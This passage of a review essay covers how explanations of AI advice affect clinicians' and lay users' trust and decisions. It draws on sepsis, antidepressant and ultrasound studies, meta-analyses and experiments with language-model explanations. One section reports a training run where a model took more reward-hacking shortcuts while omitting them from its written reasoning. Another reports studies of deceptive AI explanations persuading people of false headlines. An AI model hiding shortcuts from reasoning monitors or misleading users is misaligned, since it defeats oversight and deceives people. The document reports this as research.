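Counting only exact agreement with the AI misses much of its influence. Clinicians made the same decision as most of the senior doctors 63% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time with it. Yet of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice after clinicians saw the AI's advice, only six fully matched the AI. Some clinicians seem to have chosen a treatment that was neither the usual one nor the AI's, although the differences were not statistically significant.

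Sivaraman and colleagues saw in the recordings that 12 of the 24 clinicians "negotiated" with the advice, accepting some parts and rejecting or delaying others. One did not object to the vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first, then add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another already agreed with the general plan and was glad to let the AI set the amount of fluid.

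Seven other clinicians never let the AI affect their decisions, three either followed or overrode it completely, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Experience did not clearly determine how clinicians used the AI. The two who always accepted at least part of its advice were both senior doctors.

Negotiation is hard to classify as either relying on the advice or not. If a clinician delays the vasopressor for two hours, a researcher who records only the first decision will count the advice as rejected. But the delay may be a sensible way to check the advice, since the patient's response to the fluid will show whether the drug is necessary. The delay may also lose any benefit of giving the drug early.

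### Reasons that seem medically implausible

In the 2023 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, several doctors commented that the measurements in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. One clinician had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, but the chart listed urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood. The clinician described spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendation came from. Another could not see why low urea nitrogen would be a reason to start fluid rather than a vasopressor, and rejected the advice.

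Part of the problem may be that these explanations did not cover why the model recommended a treatment. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements, then recommends the treatment it estimates will give each group the best survival. Nagendran and colleagues listed the five measurements on which a patient was closest to the group's average. Sivaraman and colleagues used SHAP to find the measurements that best identified the group. Both methods explain why the model put a patient in a group, but not why that group should receive fluid, which is what the clinician who asked about urea nitrogen wanted to know.

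A fuller explanation might not solve the problem. A model trained on thousands of patients may detect patterns no doctor has noticed, which is one of the main reasons to use it. If a recommendation depends on such a pattern, a faithful explanation will include reasons that look strange to doctors. Nagendran and colleagues call this a paradox for people who design explanations, and doubt that doctors would find such reasons persuasive.

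Doctors have good grounds for distrusting strange reasons, because a faulty model produces them too. Suppose a model makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and gives strange reasons for 20 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Strange reasons are then a sign of error, but a doctor who rejects every recommendation that has them will reject 20 right ones to avoid 15 wrong ones. If the model relies more on unfamiliar patterns, so that 40 of its right recommendations have strange reasons, the doctor will reject 40 right ones to avoid the same 15 wrong ones.

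A developer could make the explanation more familiar by leaving out the strange measurements, but this would make it less faithful to the model. Doctors might then accept the advice for reasons that had little to do with the model's prediction, and they could not tell when the model relied on something irrelevant.

The recommendation can also seem implausible. Guidelines for sepsis generally call for fluid before vasopressors, and one clinician objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so the AI may have been right. Eight clinicians in their study expected the AI to follow the guidelines. One suggested judging the AI by whether it matched the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time, but an AI that always agreed with its user could not improve that user's decisions.

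Clinicians more often proposed checking the advice. Eleven of the 24 wanted to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see how the circulation would respond to fluid. Such a test can settle a disagreement about fluid without an explanation. Others wanted clinical trial evidence that the system improved outcomes. The doctors Nagendran and colleagues tested likewise rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than observational evidence (3.33 against 3.01 out of 5).

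Clinicians may refuse to follow the model until a trial shows that it helps patients, but the trial can't show this if the clinicians taking part ignore the model. If they follow only the advice they already agree with, the trial will provide little evidence about the advice that differs from normal practice.

### Fear of being replaced

Participants in the heart attack study often said that AI could not replace human judgement, whether or not they had just seen an explanation. One nurse worried that relying on AI would take away the thinking, and with it the prestige that comes from years of study. Panigutti and colleagues interpret these comments as fear of being replaced, and suggest this fear as one reason the explanation did not make people more willing to use the system.

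Some comments may express a different concern. A nurse who writes that there is always one patient who goes against the rules may believe that the model will be wrong about that patient. The researchers did not measure fear separately or test whether people who expressed it gave the advice less weight, so the effect of fear on decisions is unknown.

Clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues defended their role by pointing to information the AI lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. They were partly defending their professional identity, but they were right that the AI lacked this information. Physicians in the 1980 survey had also accepted computers more readily as consultants than as substitutes.

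### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Neither the heart attack study nor the 2023 sepsis study tested whether explanations protect patients from bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to such advice in a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors examined six patients and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw the advice and could change the prescription. The researchers had made up the advice, and for two of the six patients it recommended a dangerous overdose or underdose.

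Doctors changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials. The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior doctor's opinion are also counted.

These doctors told safe from unsafe advice far better than most crowd workers did in earlier experiments. But the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and specialists had confirmed beforehand that they were inappropriate. Subtler mistakes would be harder to catch. In a study of skin conditions that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 GPs disagreed with wrong AI advice.

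Unsafe advice still influenced the prescriptions. After unsafe advice, doctors moved their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min and their fluid doses by 40 ml per hour, compared with 0.01 mcg/kg/min and 80 ml per hour after safe advice. Relative to how far the advice was from their first dose, they moved about as much for unsafe advice as for safe advice. A doctor can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still shift their own prescription towards it. The doctors who shifted most also tended to ask for a second opinion, which in a real hospital might have corrected the dose.

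Junior doctors asked for senior help in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to let it go ahead. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in.

Festor and colleagues based their definition of unsafe advice on what specialists considered inappropriate, so a doctor could do well in the experiment by rejecting anything far from normal practice. The experiment therefore can't show how doctors would treat advice that was unusual but better than their own judgment. Festor and colleagues describe this problem as the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system may improve outcomes on average by departing from normal practice but occasionally be wrong without warning its users.

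### Where doctors looked

In the same simulations, every recommendation appeared on a large screen with four explanations. The first gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, and the second compared the estimated value of the recommended treatment with that of the alternatives. The third listed the most important measurements, and the fourth listed the past patients who had most influenced the model. Nagendran and colleagues used glasses that recorded where the doctors looked, and got usable recordings from 19 doctors.

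Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the increase was on the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice, doctors might be expected to study them more closely when the advice looks dangerous. Doctors also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice, which they might have done to find out what was wrong with it.

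Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest increase in attention to the explanations. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more carefully could not have exposed a fault specific to the unsafe dose. Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have caught fewer unsafe recommendations without them.

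Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Doctors gave explanations in general 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave the examples of past patients only 1.4. Yet they looked at these examples more than at any other explanation, relative to the space each took up. This may be because the examples contained a lot of text and took longer to read. Attention is therefore not a reliable measure of usefulness either, since doctors may look more at a confusing explanation than at a clear one.

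### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) compared wrong advice with and without explanations. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The simulated model recommended a drug scored 1 in two-thirds of cases and a drug scored 0 in the rest.

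Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some stated only that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four features of the patient's history that had counted towards the prediction, or gave experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Clinicians also rated how much each recommendation had helped them, from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice | Rated help with right advice | Rated help with wrong advice |
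|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Feature importance | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.54 | 3.48 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without the model's advice. Correct advice raised the average to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance, and incorrect advice lowered it to 0.299. Correct advice was twice as common but helped only about half as much as incorrect advice hurt, so the overall average with advice was 0.356, almost the same as without it. The model alone would have scored 0.667.

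Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with feature importance. This was clearly lower than their score with no advice, but not detectably lower than their score with unexplained wrong advice. Feature importance therefore failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but there is only weak evidence that it made their decisions worse. Clinicians rated wrong advice with feature importance slightly more helpful than the other kinds of wrong advice, though that difference could also be due to chance.

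Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful but used them less. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

Some of the apparent scepticism in these figures may have been careless answering. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and by word of mouth and gave each a $20 gift card. Someone choosing at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and the more familiar clinicians also chose worse drugs and were more confident in their choices.

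Clinicians often say they prefer feature importance. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians assessed three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Feature importance increased their stated trust and their sense of understanding the model more than counterfactuals or rules did. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) also preferred it, because they could take in its bar charts quickly. These preferences don't show that feature importance leads to better treatment. Brown and colleagues recorded which measurements clinicians considered important, but not what the clinicians would have done for the patient.

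### When ratings did match decisions

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), clinicians' opinions of the explanations did predict who benefited from them. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with the model's training images.

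The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, a further drop that could be due to chance. The explanations did not significantly change the clinicians' trust or how closely they followed the model, but individuals differed greatly. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who rated the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, while some of the others became less accurate (a correlation of −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error).

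The study had only ten participants, so one or two unusual people could produce much of this correlation. Nicolson and colleagues also tested many other characteristics, including age and experience, and none predicted who would benefit. The clinicians rated the explanations only after using them, so a hospital could not use these ratings to decide in advance who should see explanations.

Their result may still be compatible with the sepsis study, because the two studies compared ratings with different outcomes. Nagendran and colleagues used how close doctors' doses were to the model's, and Nicolson and colleagues used how much accuracy changed when explanations were added. A clinician might find an explanation helpful because it showed when to ignore the model. That would improve accuracy without increasing adherence, but researchers can detect the improvement only in a task with known right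 answers, which sepsis treatment does not have.

The link between ratings and decisions also depends on whether researchers compare people or explanations. Clinicians who negotiated with the sepsis advice rated it 4.6 out of 7, while the others rated it 2.8, so people who used the advice tended to value it more. But the charts that raised clinicians' ratings of the AI did not make them agree with it more often. A developer who chose the explanation that clinicians said was more useful could therefore see no change in their decisions.

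## Ratings of understanding and trust compared with behaviour across studies (2020 to 2025)

Experiments with ten sonographers or 28 healthcare workers are too small to show how well people's opinions of an explanation predict their decisions. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers using this method have found a weak link between how explainable people find a model and how much they trust it, and very little gain in accuracy when its advice comes with an explanation. The long-held view is that explainability increases trust and that explanations help people make better use of advice.

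### How closely explainability and trust go together

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for papers published between 2017 and 2024. They found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies that reported the statistics they needed. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218.

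Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who rate a model's explainability above the median will also rate their trust in it above the median. With no relationship, the figure would be 50%.

The narrow interval is for the average across studies, and individual studies differed much more. Atf and Lewis report that chance does not explain 78% of the variation between results. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. The true correlation in a new study could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the system, the explanation and the people.

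Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation between explainability and trust is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone followed a model's advice. Where people rated both, some of the correlation may also come from a good overall impression of the system, which tends to raise every rating.

Good performance may also make people feel that they understand a model. De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, had 211 people play a game in which a model advised them on which mushrooms to eat. Everyone played once with a 96% accurate model and once with a 60% accurate one. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their understanding of the better model at 4.53 and of the worse one at 3.92, although each person saw the same kind of explanation, or none, both times.

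### What explanations add to accuracy

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments in which people sorted cases into categories. Only nine articles had comparable designs and reported enough information. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) updated this work with 27 articles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is broader and uses 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone.

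All three express effects in standard deviations. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.59 is about six points and an effect of 0.07 is less than one.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no advice | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
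| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The model's advice clearly helped people, but most of the benefit came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In the first meta-analysis, adding an explanation had an effect too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations may help substantially and others may do harm. They also counted confidence scores as explanations, which makes the result harder to interpret.

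With more studies, Haag detected a small benefit, but it was largest in experiments with a high risk of bias, for example because the researchers had excluded many participants. The effect was 0.28 in those experiments and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. Feature importance had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance.

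People's accuracy can stay the same when explanations lead them to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice, so an average effect near zero doesn't mean that they ignored the explanations. Studies of appropriate reliance are more informative, but their results are not much more encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on feature importance and on similar cases among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

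In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one set of experiments, people judging hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they were 69% accurate. In a task with photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation contributes less than the person's own knowledge.

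Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give the question less attention. That recommendation goes further than this part of their evidence supports, because they were comparing different experiments, which also varied in task, participants and quality of explanation. Experiments that give the same advice with and without an explanation are a fairer test, but they have also found little benefit.

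### When people prefer the explanation that helps less

Developers often choose between explanations by asking people which they prefer, or by testing how well each one helps people predict the model's answers. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods with people's performance on real decisions.

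The study used photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the real task, another 102 people answered the question themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

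| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Stand-in task: predicted the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance on the stand-in task did not differ between the two explanations. After the real task, 63% of people preferred the list of ingredients, so a developer who went by preference would have chosen it, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the list. People felt they understood the AI about equally well with both explanations.

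The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when making their own decision. The list took more effort to use, so people may have accepted the AI's answer instead of working through the list. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the stand-in task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

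Explanations did better in this experiment than in the pooled results. People were 74% accurate with explained advice and 68% accurate with unexplained advice. But a developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the explanation that was worse at exposing mistakes.

Ratings can also make an explanation look more harmful than it is. In the mushroom game, people who saw LIME's feature importance gave the model an average trust score of 4.98, compared with 4.50 for people who saw no explanation. Trust was higher for the inaccurate model as well as the accurate one, and de Brito Duarte and colleagues warn that explanations seem to cause overreliance on poor models. Yet people's choices in the game point the other way:

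| | Followed the accurate model | Followed the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84% | 84% |
| Feature importance | 93% | 75% |

People shown feature importance followed the good model more and the poor one less than the other group did, which is roughly what appropriate reliance requires. Averaged over both models, the two groups followed the advice equally often, which hid this benefit. LIME's display also showed how uncertain the model was, and this may have helped more than the list of features. These rates combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether people rejected the wrong recommendations.

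Trust ratings predict some behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, participants who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice. They also used its explanations more often, though this correlation was only 0.26. Such results come from comparing people, not explanations, so they don't show that higher-rated explanations lead to better decisions. The intensive care doctors' ratings of the explanations did not even predict how closely they followed the advice.

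### The illusion of understanding

People can feel that they understand a model when they have no information about how it works. In the real meal task, participants who saw only the AI's answer rated their understanding of how it had made the recommendation at an average of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations raised this average only to 3.84.

This illusion arises because people reading an explanation can judge whether it is clear and plausible but can't see what the model computed. Low fidelity therefore reduces their feeling of understanding only if the explanation looks odd.

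Asking people to predict the model's answers is a better test. In the stand-in task, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the AI had misidentified the food, they were right only about 40% of the time. The researchers had told them the true fat content, and they may have expected the AI to get it right. This test also has limits, since people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations but caught more of its mistakes with one of them.

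Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested explanations of random predictions. They asked 162 people to predict strokes, rain or whether water was safe to drink, with help from SAL3, a supposed machine-learning system. The researchers selected cases so that SAL3's random answers were right half the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, for example that 86% of people with similar values for certain features were at low risk of a stroke. The figures came from real records but played no part in SAL3's predictions.

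When SAL3 disagreed with people's first answer, the odds that they switched were 2.2 times as high with an explanation, though the true figure could be from 1.04 to 4.56. The odds of a higher trust rating were 2.7 times as high with an explanation. People also became more confident in their final answers.

Trust and reliance rose together in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, as the long-held view predicts, but neither was warranted. They argue that explanations have the most influence when people can't easily judge the answer for themselves, and think this could explain why explanations raise trust in some experiments but not in others. Their experiment used only tasks that were hard to judge, so it did not test whether explanations have less influence on easier ones.

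### Should understanding lead to trust?

The case for the explainability-trust hypothesis is partly philosophical. People have a reason to trust a model if they understand how it reaches its predictions and the basis for those predictions is the kind that supports good decisions. MYCIN's builders had earlier made much the same argument.

Explanations can also give people a reason to distrust a model, by showing that its reasons are bad. Visser and colleagues point out that explanations can help people identify wrong predictions as well as right ones, but that researchers who speak of increasing trust tend to emphasise identifying the right ones. Aiming only to increase trust can lead developers to choose misleading explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as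 with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

Another objection is that people need trust mainly when they can't check. Visser and colleagues quote an influential definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". A nurse who could confirm every step behind a warning would not need to trust the model, so a good enough explanation might replace trust instead of increasing it. In practice, though, she will not check every warning, and good reasons for the first ten may justify trusting the eleventh.

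Trust also depends on more than competence. In the same theory, people consider whether the other party means them well and has acceptable principles, and an explanation of a prediction gives little information about either. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. Detailed accounts of the calculation had little effect on them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it.

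Philosophers also disagree about whether an inaccurate explanation can produce understanding. Some hold that only accurate explanations can, some allow a few inaccuracies, and others hold that even inaccurate explanations sometimes can. LIME's simplified model of a complicated network might give a person real understanding on the more permissive views but not on the strict one. SAL3's explanations seem less likely to produce understanding on any of these views, because its predictions were random.

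Visser and colleagues propose treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. A nurse might expect a model to be useful and still watch for its mistakes. Researchers have done little to test this, but a questionnaire that measures only trust could miss the wariness that leads people to check. In *Show me the evidence*, relying on the underlying evidence was associated with lower trust in the AI. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

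## Explanations in prose from language models (2023 to 2026)

Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. Earlier explanations took more effort to produce. MYCIN's came from a record of the rules it had used, LIME had to run a model on many altered copies of a case, and the explanations of SAL3's random predictions had to use figures from real records. Now a nurse can ask ChatGPT why a patient is likely to have a heart attack, or why the same patient is unlikely to, and get a convincing paragraph either way.

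Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and also why the wrong answer was. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In their experiment, 308 people then rated from 1 to 7 how well such explanations justified the answers. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

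A prediction can therefore seem well explained no matter what produced it. The explanation can even come from a different model from the one that made the prediction, as in the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Fluent explanations can have low fidelity, even in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model can use this text to work out the answer, but the text can still omit whatever determined the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

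*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts (ways to get a good score without doing the task properly) in the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

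Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was taking more. Even at the start of training, the reasoning omitted more than a tenth of the shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so these percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

Users often assume that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine of them thought its responses showed at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses cited sources or worked through a problem step by step. Some participants who knew more about language models disagreed. One thought the explanations described "how a normal person would reach the answer".

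Low fidelity matters less when people can check the argument itself. For example, an explanation of the answer about Brazil gives two population figures, which anyone can look up without knowing how the model produced its answer.

### Used cars and agreeing assessments

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had all bought or evaluated a used car before, but none were professionals. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the model's advice was right 75% of the time.

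The researchers had asked the model about each car three times: once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications and once with both. The answer based on both was the overall advice, which every participant saw. Half of them also saw the two separate assessments, and half of each group saw written explanations. Rounded to whole numbers, the results were:

| Shown with the overall advice | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
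|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance (here, the share of correct decisions) by 2.1 percentage points without the separate assessments and by 3.8 with them. The gain came from people following correct advice more often, since they overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). All four groups would have made more correct decisions by always following the model's advice.

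When the photographs and specifications led to the same assessment, showing people both assessments raised the rate at which they followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. This effect was more worrying because agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. The researchers had selected the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

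People may have treated the two assessments as independent opinions. Suppose two appraisers are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 58% of cars, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time, so a buyer has good reason to be reassured. If one appraiser copies the other, they will always agree but still be right only 70% of the time. Both assessments in the experiment came from the same model, so the same mistaken assumptions could have affected how it assessed the photographs and the specifications.

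The experiment did not test whether people reasoned this way. Participants also never learned which decisions were correct, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative.

When the assessments disagreed, showing them barely changed how often people overrode wrong advice (46.2% of the time without seeing the disagreement, 46.7% when they saw it). Perhaps the explanations didn't help because each one supported only its own assessment. A buyer could read that the car looked well kept and that its mileage was high for the price, but not which of these should count for more.

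### Arguments for false headlines

A language model can also argue for a false claim. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive such arguments are. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could change their answer. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, meaning that the AI called a true headline false or a false one true. Some participants saw only verdicts, and others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020.

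An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), estimated that a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and that an explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than deceptive verdicts alone did.

The researchers also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is less convincing, because an honest explanation often has less room to change a rating. If someone rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. Comparing deceptive verdicts with and without explanations is fairer, since both push people in the same direction.

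Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not detectably better protected from deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Because participants rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence rather than expertise.

The 2024 version also tested trivia, and one of its examples shows how easily a fluent explanation can mislead even careful readers. The statement that a plane's black box is black is labelled true. The explanation labelled honest describes the box's matt black paint, while the one labelled deceptive correctly says that the box is bright orange. The researchers had checked the explanations themselves but apparently missed this error. The 2025 results come only from the headlines, so the error does not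 affect them.

### Mistakes that readers can find in the text

A prose explanation can help people check an answer when it contains something they can test, such as a calculation, a chain of reasoning or a claim they can compare with a document. If it offers only plausible reasons, people have to judge the answer by how convincing it sounds, and wrong answers can sound as convincing as right ones.

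Readers can sometimes detect a wrong answer from its explanation alone. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. In one case, ChatGPT answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share just under half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

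The contradictions made people more sceptical, but about seven in ten still accepted an answer even when its own explanation showed it was wrong. Only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so other differences between the questions may account for some of the effect.

Danry and colleagues found something similar when an explanation did not support its verdict. For example, an AI might argue that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change because factories freeze-dry vaccines, which uses energy. Those facts are true, but they don't show that vaccine production is even a large cause. Explanations with this kind of gap raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points less than explanations whose facts, if true, would have proved the verdict. They made no detectable difference for true headlines.

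Readers can't detect invented facts by checking the logic of an explanation that is consistent. If ChatGPT had given Brazil's population as 300 million, its explanation would have supported its wrong answer. Both studies also used models that are now well behind the best ones. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer such clues when an answer is wrong.

### Sources and evidence

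Readers who suspect that a fact in an explanation is invented need something outside the explanation to check it. Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources would help. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

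| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

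The best choice still depends on the model's accuracy. Theta was right half the time, and people were correct on 52.6% of questions with sources alone, 47.7% with an explanation alone and 51.5% with both. If they responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2%, 72.1% and 74.2%. Adding the explanation to the sources would then help, because the right answers it led people to accept would outnumber the wrong ones.

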